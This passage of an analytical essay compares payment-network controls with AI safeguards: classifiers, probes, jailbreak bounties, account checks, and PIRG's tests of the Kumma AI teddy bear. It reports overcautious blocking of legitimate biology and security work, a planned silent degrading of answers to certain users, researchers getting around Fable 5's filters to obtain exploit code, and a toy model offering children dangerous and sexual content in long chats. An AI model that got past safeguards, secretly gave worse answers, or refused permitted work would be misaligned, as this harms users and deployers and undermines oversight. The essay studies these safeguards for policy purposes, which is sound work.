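Tokenisation reduces the number of places that need protecting. The customer types a card number into a form that a payment processor controls. The processor or the network stores the number and gives the merchant a token, a substitute number that works only in limited circumstances, such as for payments to that merchant. The merchant can use the token to issue a refund or charge for next month's subscription. A thief who steals the merchant's tokens generally cannot use them elsewhere.

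The protection would fail if merchants kept their own lists matching tokens to real card numbers, so Mastercard forbids merchants and their acquirers from creating such lists. Prices also encourage merchants to switch to tokens. In its *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025), PayPal told merchants that a fee on payments that use an ordinary card number and skip an extra identity check called 3DS was rising from 2.5 to 7.5 basis points, or from 2.5 to 7.5 cents on a $100 sale. The increase matters little to a corner shop but could cost a large online retailer millions of dollars.

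A merchant that never receives card numbers has much less to secure, but it must still protect its checkout page. An attacker who changes the code on that page can copy the card number as the customer types it, before a token replaces it.

### Moving the cost of counterfeit cards

Until October 2015, the issuer usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in an American shop. The networks then moved the loss to whichever side had not adopted chips, which make cards much harder to copy than the older magnetic stripe. If a criminal copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy at a shop whose terminal could not read chips, the acquirer had to pay and could pass the loss on to the shop. If both sides had chip technology, or neither did, the issuer still paid. Visa's rulebook (2024) still lists this kind of counterfeit fraud as a separate ground on which a bank can dispute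 a payment.

The networks did not have to inspect terminals or order merchants to buy new ones. A jeweller with expensive stock had a strong reason to upgrade quickly, while a café selling $4 coffees could wait. Each merchant could compare the cost of a terminal with the fraud it expected the terminal to prevent, which is close to what Calabresi recommended.

Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at US merchants that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. This figure excludes merchants that had not upgraded, where criminals could still use copied magnetic stripes.

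Online fraud rose over the same period. A chip cannot protect a payment when the customer types the card number into a website. In a 2018 study of payment fraud, the Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud in online and other remote payments rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Remote fraud grew by more than in-person fraud shrank. Some criminals very probably switched from in-person to remote fraud, but online shopping was also growing, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the increase came from switching.

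### Cutting off the shops behind spam

Chips and tokens help merchants that want to prevent fraud. Other merchants sell illegal goods deliberately, and two studies examined whether the card networks could put them out of business.

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. For the shops that sold medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software, they recorded who registered each domain name and who hosted each website. They also placed more than 100 orders, and for 76 of these a cooperating card issuer told them which bank had received the money.

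The 76 payments went through only 13 acquirers. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by spam volume. This figure assumes that all shops in the same sales programme used the same bank, which the test orders largely confirmed. A spammer could replace a domain name for as little as a dollar and rent a new server almost immediately, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks wanted the business. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that payment was the best place to intervene, and suggested that American issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks involved.

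Brand owners soon reported such shops to the networks, which gave researchers a chance to test the idea. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales programmes for over two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They made 429 successful purchases, all with Visa cards, through 30 acquirers. Accounts reported by a brand owner nearly always disappeared within 30 days.

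The researchers then looked at what happened to the next order from the same programme:

| Result of the next order | After a reported account disappeared (48 accounts) | After any other account disappeared (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Reports forced sellers to change banks. Changing banks was expensive because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's takings for three to six months, and the seller could lose all of the withheld money. But the share of sellers that stopped taking payments altogether was only slightly higher after a report.

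The software sellers did much worse than this average. From November 2011 a large software company targeted all of their programmes and reported each new account as it appeared. Many test orders began to fail, and a user of a Russian-language forum wrote that every such programme had closed. Two programmes kept their banks by removing that company's software from sale, but they continued to pirate other companies' products.

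The pharmacies were richer, and brand owners pursued them less thoroughly. Some pharmacies began phoning new customers or demanding identity documents, which kept out investigators but also drove away real buyers. One marketer complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. Others replaced branded drugs with generic versions so that trademark owners had no grounds for complaint. Many also disguised their business with false business codes. At the start of the study, nearly 90% of medicine payments carried the correct code, but by its last two months close to 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries.

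Together the studies show that a card network can seriously damage an illegal trade if few banks will serve it and somebody keeps reporting the sellers' new accounts. Occasional reports mostly raise the sellers' costs. Both studies are more than a decade old, and sellers can now take cryptocurrency more easily than they could then.

### Lawful games and AI images

Rule 5.12.7 is harder to apply to legal goods. Mastercard says it can prohibit anything it considers unacceptable, including a product that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value", such as images of nonconsensual sexual behaviour. In 2025 this rule became central to a dispute about video games.

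Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had complained about games depicting rape and incest on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. It said Steam had ignored its complaints for months, so in July 2025 it published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving Steam and a smaller shop, itch.io, while they sold such games. Within days Steam banned content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed hundreds of games. Later that month itch.io hid all its adult works from search and browsing while it reviewed them.

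Mastercard said on August 1 that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Visa also said it did not make moral judgements about legal purchases. But Valve, which owns Steam, said Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had dealt with processors and acquirers instead. According to Valve, the processors rejected its policy of selling any legal game and cited rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

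Both accounts may be accurate. Mastercard's rule could affect games that Mastercard never reviewed, because an acquirer facing a possible $200,000 charge may interpret a vague rule more strictly than the network would. Valve also had no contract with Mastercard under which it could demand an explanation.

The processors attributed the restrictions to banks. PayPal told Valve that its acquiring bank had stopped handling Steam payments in some currencies. Itch.io said that Stripe, one of its processors, could not support sexually explicit content because of restrictions from its banking partners. Itch.io soon made free adult works searchable again, but had to look for another processor before it could do the same for paid ones.

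Developers and the International Game Developers Association objected that vague rules had restricted lawful work, and some LGBTQ creators said they had lost their audience overnight. Collective Shout replied that it had asked for the removal of games about rape, incest and child abuse, not all adult games. Both complaints are understandable, since Itch.io hosts too many works to check each one in a few days and hid the whole category instead.

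A similar dispute affected Civitai, a website where people share AI image models and generate pictures with them. In spring 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content under pressure from payment companies, but its card processor still withdrew in May because the site allowed explicit images. Civitai then banned models made to depict real people. It said specialist payment companies required the ban for talks to continue, and it also cited new laws on AI-generated content.

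The ban was easier to justify than the removal of lawful fiction, because people had used such models to make sexual images of women without their consent. But it also covered harmless uses, such as drawing a politician for satire. Payment companies could threaten Civitai's income without being able to tell these uses apart. People who had already downloaded a model could keep using it on their own computers.

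### The American response to account closures

In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, that directed US banking regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to press banks to drop customers. It also directed them to look for banks that had refused service because of someone's politics, religion or lawful business.

In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reported that the nine largest had restricted some lawful industries, including adult entertainment. This supports the argument that banks sometimes exclude whole categories of legal businesses. However, the executive order applied to regulators and banks and did not change the card networks' brand rules. The Fair Access to Banking Act, which senators reintroduced in early 2025, would also restrict card networks.

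### The five questions applied to security and content

| Question | Card security | Lawful but disputed content |
|---|---|---|
| Is a breach recognisable there? | Partly. The network can tell whether a shop read the chip, but not how it stores data. | Rarely. A payment carries a code for the merchant's type of business, not the title of a game. |
| Is one response right for all? | Mostly. Few honest merchants need to keep card numbers. | No. A rule broad enough for processors to apply quickly also catches serious fiction and satire. |
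| Is the layer unavoidable? | Nearly, for merchants that want to take cards. Criminals can move from shops to websites. | Nearly, for sites that depend on card sales. Free sites and downloaded AI models can manage without. |
| Has its operator a reason to act? | Yes. Fraud costs issuers money and makes customers trust cards less. | Yes, but mainly a reason to remove content. |
| Can errors be corrected? | Often. A bank can refund a fraudulent payment or a mistaken fine. | Partly. A shop can list a game again, but its creator has lost sales in the meantime. |

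Security and content rules differ most in the incentives they give acquirers. Somebody loses money and complains when an acquirer is too lax about security, but an acquirer that is too strict about content loses almost nothing. At the average fee of 0.28%, it earns less than six cents on the sale of a $20 game, so it has little reason to find out whether a disputed game is allowed.

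## Safeguards in the model and in the filters around it

A card network usually cannot see what a shop has sold, but a model provider can read both the request and the answer, so it can apply a rule to what the user asked for.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user of a chemistry tutoring app asks how to make a nerve agent. The app adds its standing instructions and sends everything to the provider's API.

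The provider may first run the request through an input classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks requests of a given kind. If the request passes, the main model will probably decline it because of refusal training, in which the provider showed the model many harmful and harmless requests and rewarded it for declining the harmful ones and answering the rest. If the model starts to answer anyway, an output classifier can read the text as it appears and stop the answer partway.

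*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes this arrangement. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which the researchers use to generate training examples for the classifiers. When the list changes, they can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

A classifier that checks only a model's answer can miss harm that is obvious when the answer is read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built a classifier that checks both together. They later put a probe in front of it, which requires less computation. A probe is a small formula that uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Only the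 exchanges it flags go on to the full classifier.

Anthropic used the same two stages to screen for hacking in Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes what happens after a flag. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. The API returns a block by default, with a code for the category of refusal. A deployer can turn on the automatic handover or write software that tries another model. If the tutoring company does neither, its users get no answer.

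Anthropic at first planned one safeguard that users would not see. Fable 5 would become less effective if a request looked like work on building a rival frontier model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions. Anthropic soon changed the plan so that such requests would be visibly handed to an Opus model instead. The change matters to deployers because a business that doesn't know it received a worse answer can't correct it or warn its customers.

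### What travels with the model

| Safeguard | Where it sits | If another company runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the model's parameters | It comes along |
| Probe | On the server that runs the model | The new host must install one |
| Classifiers | On the provider's servers, as separate models | They stay behind |
| Handover to a weaker model | In the provider's routing software | It stays behind |
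| Standing instructions | In the deployer's software | Each deployer writes its own |

Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, including refusal training, but controls on the platform can survive it.

Anthropic sells the same parameters under two names, so comparing the two products can show what the filters add. Fable 5 is for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer filters and is for a small group of vetted organisations. The filters make a very large difference on hacking tasks. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after 27 turns on average, and the model had often done a fair amount of work by then.

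The filters added no measurable protection against harmful requests in general. Anthropic tested 16 policy areas in seven languages, with one message per test. Mythos 5 without filters responded harmlessly to 97.1% of the harmful requests, and Fable 5 with its filters to 96.9%. The new filters cover only a few subjects, such as hacking and biology, so nearly all of the protection on subjects such as violent extremism or surveillance comes from training.

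### Requests that nearly every deployer would refuse

A provider can refuse requests for sexual material about children for all of its customers, and hardly any will object, because no bank, school or hospital needs a chatbot that will write it. In Anthropic's single-message tests, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to every harmful request about child safety. Through the API, it also refused none of the harmless requests, which matters to parents and teachers asking how to protect a child. However, these are the easiest tests to pass, and Anthropic still reported room for improvement in some areas of child safety.

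Serious help with biological weapons is similar. The possible harm is so great that losing a few customers hardly counts against a ban. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 (which is separate from the classifiers' list) includes both subjects in its hard constraints, which no deployer or user can lift.

For most other requests, Claude's constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large. This approach suits a shared layer because it receives the same message from many different people.

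A filter that enforces a widely accepted ban can still block work that nobody wanted to ban. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that it did so because dangerous and beneficial biology often involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

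In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Patients asking about lab results benefited most. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design were still handed over, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional drug development. A drug company may therefore be unable to use the product even if it fully agrees with the ban on weapons.

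### When defenders and attackers send the same words

A programmer pastes in some code and asks the model to find its security flaws. The programmer may maintain the code and want to fix it, or may be planning to break into a company that uses it. If both kinds of programmer send identical requests, no one could tell them apart from the text alone. The provider has to apply one rule to both or find out who they are.

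Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Despite the margin, researchers at Amazon found a way around the filters that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, and Anthropic suspended both models until July 1. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

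That repair may have done little to protect anyone. According to Anthropic, every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but others can easily check its claim. When an attacker can get the same answer elsewhere, a block at one provider mostly inconveniences that provider's honest customers.

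By September Anthropic was permitting more cybersecurity work. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the new model could look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, and for scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model. The cybersecurity filters were expected to interrupt users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about 60% less often per session. Part of that drop comes from permitting more, so it does not measure how much better the classifiers have become at telling requests apart. Security professionals who pass a check can get looser filters.

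### Break rates and what they measure

The fullest published figures on provider classifiers come from Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic. They invited people to attack successive versions of their classifier system. Each attacker looked for a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

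| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Real traffic flagged | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in cost is real and large. The original 2025 classifiers added 23% to the computing needed to run the model, which was a serious obstacle to using them widely. The last system in the table costs about a fortieth as much as the second. (The cost column compares the filters with one another and not with the model they protect.)

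The evidence that the last system is also the hardest to break is much weaker. If it failed at the same rate as the third system, we would expect one or two breaks in 198,000 attempts, and the attackers found one. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and none got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But expert attackers using automated tools outside the bounty programme found methods that worked broadly against the third system, so a bounty can make a filter look safer than it is.

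A successful attack does not always give the attacker a good answer. Cunningham and colleagues examined two methods that cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

Cunningham and colleagues compare flagging 0.05% of traffic with the 0.38% flagged by the original 2025 system, which suggests a sevenfold improvement. But their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, and the two systems in between both flagged less than the final one.

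Anthropic tested safeguards against hacking with an automated attacker built from a version of Claude without the usual safety training. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get another model to finish a short task, and could rewind the conversation whenever a filter blocked it. It succeeded on 5% of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, which had lighter filters. The tasks were mostly simple, and some had legitimate uses, so the 5% probably overstates the danger from that attacker.

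Human experts made faster progress than these results might suggest. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about attacking computers. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to take several harmful steps in a row, though it could not reliably complete long tasks. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, each limited to one task. Contestants attacked similar filters on Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, had no API access, and could not rewind a blocked conversation.

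Filters of this kind delay attackers. Anthropic itself thinks that making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Nobody knows how to comply with a law that requires providers to prevent every harmful answer. Providers could, however, meet a duty to test their filters, repair known failures and report the results.

Outsiders would need to be able to check those results, but the filters make this difficult. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8 as a fallback. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%.

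### A hypothetical day of traffic

Very rare harms create a problem that can be easy to miss when a classifier's accuracy figures are good. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, and one in a million is seriously harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. These wrongly blocked requests are called false positives.

Of about 100 million requests that day, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests, or about 100,000, so only about one block in 1,050 is correct. If a person spent one minute reviewing each block, the provider would need more than 200 reviewers working eight hours a day.

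Raising the classifier's detection rate to 99% hardly changes this, because it catches only four more harmful requests and still wrongly blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. Adding a second classifier helps much more. If it checks everything the first one flagged, confirms 95% of the harmful requests and clears 99% of the harmless ones, the provider catches about 90 harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 1,000 harmless ones.

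This calculation assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same innocent question about pesticides, the second adds little. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a classifier were less similar than those of two classifiers, which helps explain why combining a probe with a classifier worked so well.

The 0.05% of requests that their system flagged in December 2025 would be 50,000 a day at this imaginary provider. They did not report how many of the flagged requests were harmful. If serious misuse is as rare as in the example, nearly all of the flags were mistakes.

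Those mistakes affect some deployers more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with did. A toxicology laboratory may therefore face wrongful blocks far more often than a shoe shop's chatbot. Fable 5's broader filters affected many more people. At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so that figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%.

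### What a deployer can loosen

Some wrongful blocks would disappear if each deployer could adjust the safeguards for its own users. The large providers all allow some adjustment, but on different terms.

Google gives deployers the most direct control. Its Gemini API has filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and the deployer chooses how strict each one is. Google left these filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. Separate protections, including those against content that endangers children, always apply.

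For the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud, Microsoft grades requests and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and by default blocks anything graded medium or high. A deployer can set the filter to block only content graded high, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off.

OpenAI relies more on written instructions. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's rules above the deployer's instructions and the deployer's above the user's. A deployer can change many defaults, such as how a model handles a sensitive subject, but not the top-ranked rules, which include a ban on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI also offers a free moderation classifier that deployers can choose to add to their products.

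Anthropic's constitution likewise lets deployers change Claude's defaults within limits. For example, if a deployer gives Claude good reason to believe that its users are doctors, Claude can say more about maximum drug doses. The constitution also warns that people may pretend to be doctors to get such answers. These instructions affect the trained model, but to loosen Fable's filters on hacking or biology, a customer must apply to one of Anthropic's access programmes.

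A setting that a deployer can change with one line of code puts very little burden on honest businesses, but it offers no protection against a dishonest one. Requiring the provider's approval gives better protection but adds delay and paperwork, which burden a two-person company more than a bank. Under either method, a deployer that loosens a filter takes on a larger residual duty, because it must now catch what the filter would have caught.

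### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of the model. Their best-known example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords. A marketer and a thief can both ask for a persuasive email, and the model has no way to distinguish them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming email.

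Anthropic's own results also support the view that context matters. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.9% of harmful requests through the API with no standing instructions, and to 98.5% with the instructions Anthropic uses in its claude.ai app. The model's parameters were the same in both tests. Wrongful refusals also rose with the instructions, from 0.01% to 0.49% of harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 likewise found that safety instructions in the app improved the handling of harmful requests.

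The argument is weaker for requests that are dangerous whoever sends them. Working instructions for a biological weapon need no further context to be harmful, and there is no equivalent of an email scanner to stop a reader from using them in a laboratory. It makes sense to stop that answer at the model, even if a filter will sometimes fail.

European law is another reason to act there. Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, and AI agents are not necessarily high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, whereas the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against it. For an agent outside the high-risk category, the model provider may be the only company with detailed guidance on preventing misuse. But Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise rules built around individual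 models or systems, because such rules are likely to miss risks that arise when companies deploy agents. This criticism is compatible with much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

The disagreement narrows further when we separate the model from the company that runs it. The model has only the text it is given, while the company also has the customer's account, payment details and past requests. The company can use these records to tell a security firm from a stranger, which refusal training cannot teach the model to do.

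Some protection will still depend on the deployer's instructions. Anthropic found that the model underlying Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic largely fixed the problem before release by changing the standing instructions in claude.ai, and planned to improve the training of later models. A company that builds a counselling app on the API does not receive those instructions, so it has to find the weakness in its own tests and write its own instructions.

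## Identity checks, monitoring and suspension at the API

Every request to a model provider's API comes from an account, so the provider can check who its customers are, monitor what they do over time and cut them off. If it keeps records, it can detect patterns that a classifier checking one exchange at a time would miss, such as twenty related questions from the same customer over a week.

### Six controls on an account

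| Control | What goes in | What the provider decides | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | A name and a payment card, sometimes a government ID | Whether to open the account or unlock a more capable model | What the customer will really build |
| End-user identifier | A code the deployer attaches to each user's requests | Which user to block, leaving the others alone | Who the user is, or whether one person has several codes |
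| Rate limit | The number and size of requests per minute or day | How much the account may use | Why the customer needs that much |
| Retained logs | Requests, answers, times and account details | What to examine after a flag or complaint | Anything it has deleted or never recorded |
| Abuse detection across requests | Flags and patterns in the account's history | Whether to warn, review or restrict the customer | The customer's other accounts and other providers |
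| Suspension | The results of monitoring, or a complaint | Whether to cut the customer off | Where the customer goes next |

Most sign-up checks are light. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government ID before they can use some of its more advanced models through the API. Ansari notes that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances. An ID helps a provider trace a customer and makes it harder for a banned customer to return, but it gives the provider no information about the customer's product.

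A homework helper with 100,000 pupils looks like a single customer to the provider. If one pupil keeps asking how to make explosives, the provider can complain to the deployer or suspend it, but it can block only that pupil if the deployer sends an end-user identifier with each request. This identifier is usually a scrambled version of the username. The deployer assigns it, so a dishonest deployer can attach a new one to every request.

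Rate limits slow down anyone who needs many responses, such as a fraudster writing thousands of personalised emails, but they do little against someone who needs ten good answers about a pathogen.

Detecting abuse across requests is difficult. Suppose a provider reviews any account with ten flagged requests in a month. It will catch someone who sends 40 such requests from one account, but not if the same person sends eight from each of five accounts. A popular app with a million honest users may collect ten mistaken flags in an afternoon. If the provider then suspends the app, all of those users lose access until somebody reverses the decision.

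Ansari rated how well such controls hold up against four groups (developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners) at three levels of capability, or twelve combinations in all. Account identity and request tracing applied to six combinations, and Ansari judged these controls adequate in two, partly adequate in two and inadequate in two. Rate limits were adequate in two and partly adequate in four. These are one researcher's judgements, not test results, but they fit the pattern in the examples above, where account controls work best on people who aren't trying very hard to avoid them.

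### Four roles for cloud companies

The best-known proposal for checks of this kind concerns the companies that rent out computing power for AI. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give these companies four roles:

- A **securer** protects AI models and customers' data from theft and attack.
- A **record keeper** stores information about which customers used how much computing power.
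- A **verifier** checks customers' identities and some of what they say about their work.
- An **enforcer** restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. Banks do it under rules against money laundering.

US law came closest to requiring the record-keeping role. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, called for rules under which American cloud companies would identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation left in place a January 2021 executive order that also calls for cloud companies to identify foreign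 customers, but that order too depends on a Commerce Department rule.

The order did not give cloud companies the wider verification and enforcement roles that Heim and colleagues proposed adding. Cloud companies already have some older duties that resemble the four roles. For example, European data protection law requires them to secure personal data, and other laws cover child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. None of these laws was written with AI training in mind.

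### From a few training runs to millions of requests

Heim and colleagues had in mind customers whose computing jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A cloud company that rents thousands of chips to one customer knows that customer well. From billing records and basic technical data, it can probably tell whether a job is training a model and how much computing the job uses, without reading the customer's files. But it cannot tell what data the customer is training on or whether they ran a particular safety test.

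Heim and colleagues excluded services that sell access to ready-made models from their proposal, though they thought the same roles could help there. Ansari argues that the idea does apply to APIs, but that nobody has worked out how to run it. API requests are small and very numerous, and software often generates them.

Cost is part of the difficulty. Suppose a proper background check takes $500 of staff time. That is a thousandth of one percent of the bill for a customer spending $50 million on a training run, but more than two years' revenue from a developer who spends $20 a month on an API.

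Spending is also a poor guide to danger at the API. A request for help with a weapon may cost less than a cent, and the heaviest users may be shops answering questions about deliveries. Looking at the biggest customers first makes sense for a cloud company that only rents out chips, because a very large training run may produce a very capable model. Unlike that company, the API provider can read what its customers send, but doing so creates the privacy problem described below.

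### Verified access for security and biology

Providers have dealt with the cost by checking most customers lightly and looking harder at those who want help that the standard filters block.

OpenAI announced a programme for life-science research alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI considers each applicant's intended use, ties to a government or another trusted organisation, biosafety and security controls, and legal compliance. For approved customers, it lifts some of the refusals and filters that would otherwise block biology answers. It keeps the model's safety training and can still act against a customer's account.

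The checks for security work can be lighter. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, accepts individuals who verify their identity and companies that apply for a whole team. It reduces interruptions to defensive work such as finding software flaws, but members still may not steal data or test systems without permission. Anthropic has two levels of access, the looser filters and the Mythos 5 model described earlier.

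In Anthropic's own Chrome test, Fable 5's standard filters flagged nearly every attempt, so being approved for looser filters could make a very large difference to a professional or an impostor. The test did not measure how well Anthropic chooses whom to approve. To judge that, we would need to know how many legitimate applicants it turns away and how many approved customers it later has to suspend.

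Verifying a user's identity does not rule out misuse. A genuine penetration tester can attack a company that never hired them, and a thief can take over a verified account. Checks that rely on institutional affiliation also work better for universities and drug companies than for the independent researchers who find many software flaws.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, sells a $99 teddy bear called Kumma with a microphone and speaker inside. When a child talks to Kumma, it sends the child's words to a language model and speaks the reply. In 2025 the default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though owners could choose another on FoloToy's website.

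*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of Kumma and two other AI toys by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. When the testers switched the toy to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to strike a match.

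In short conversations about sex or drugs, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. It did much worse in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In one, a tester mentioned "kink" after talking about the cartoon Peppa Pig and ideas for a date, and Kumma described several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In others, it explained sexual positions and brought up role play between teachers and students, and between parents and children, without prompting.

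The testers were adults who kept returning to the subject, and they acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. But Kumma introduced some of the worst ideas itself. OpenAI had already said in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

The other toys did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket that also appeared to use OpenAI's technology, stayed within its limits even in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, retained little of the conversation between prompts, so the testers could not lead it gradually towards a forbidden subject. This suggests much of a toy's safety depended on what its maker had added to the model.

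PIRG asked OpenAI why other companies could use its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its policies, which require those companies to "keep minors safe", and said it provided tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. It also confirmed that it does not let anyone under 13 use its models. Murray and colleagues could not find out whether toymakers had to use the detection tools.

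PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day. "We suspended this developer for violating our policies," OpenAI said in a statement quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its products and told PIRG it had begun an "end-to-end safety audit", according to Notebookcheck's *ChuckyGPT AI teddy bear for toddlers gives dangerous answers OpenAI blocks it*. R.J. Cross, one of the testers, called the removal "a good step but far from a systemic fix" in CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025).

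Kumma was soon on sale again. KnowTechie noticed that FoloToy's website now offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models and concluded that OpenAI had quietly restored access. But AFP found a statement on the website that Kumma now used Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

PIRG asked OpenAI about this while preparing a follow-up report in March 2026. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1. Outsiders can't tell whether FoloToy was advertising a model it didn't have, had opened an account under another name, or had bought access through a reseller.

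Opening a new account would not have been difficult. For the same follow-up, PIRG signed up as a developer with five providers. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating a children's teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time. According to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, the three were Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's question did not prevent the testers from building the bear. However, PIRG built these chatbots only as a test, so monitoring had little time to catch them.

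In November 2026 PIRG published new tests of seven AI toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. By then FoloToy had lost its OpenAI account, halted sales, carried out an audit and apparently changed models, so we cannot say which of these caused the change.

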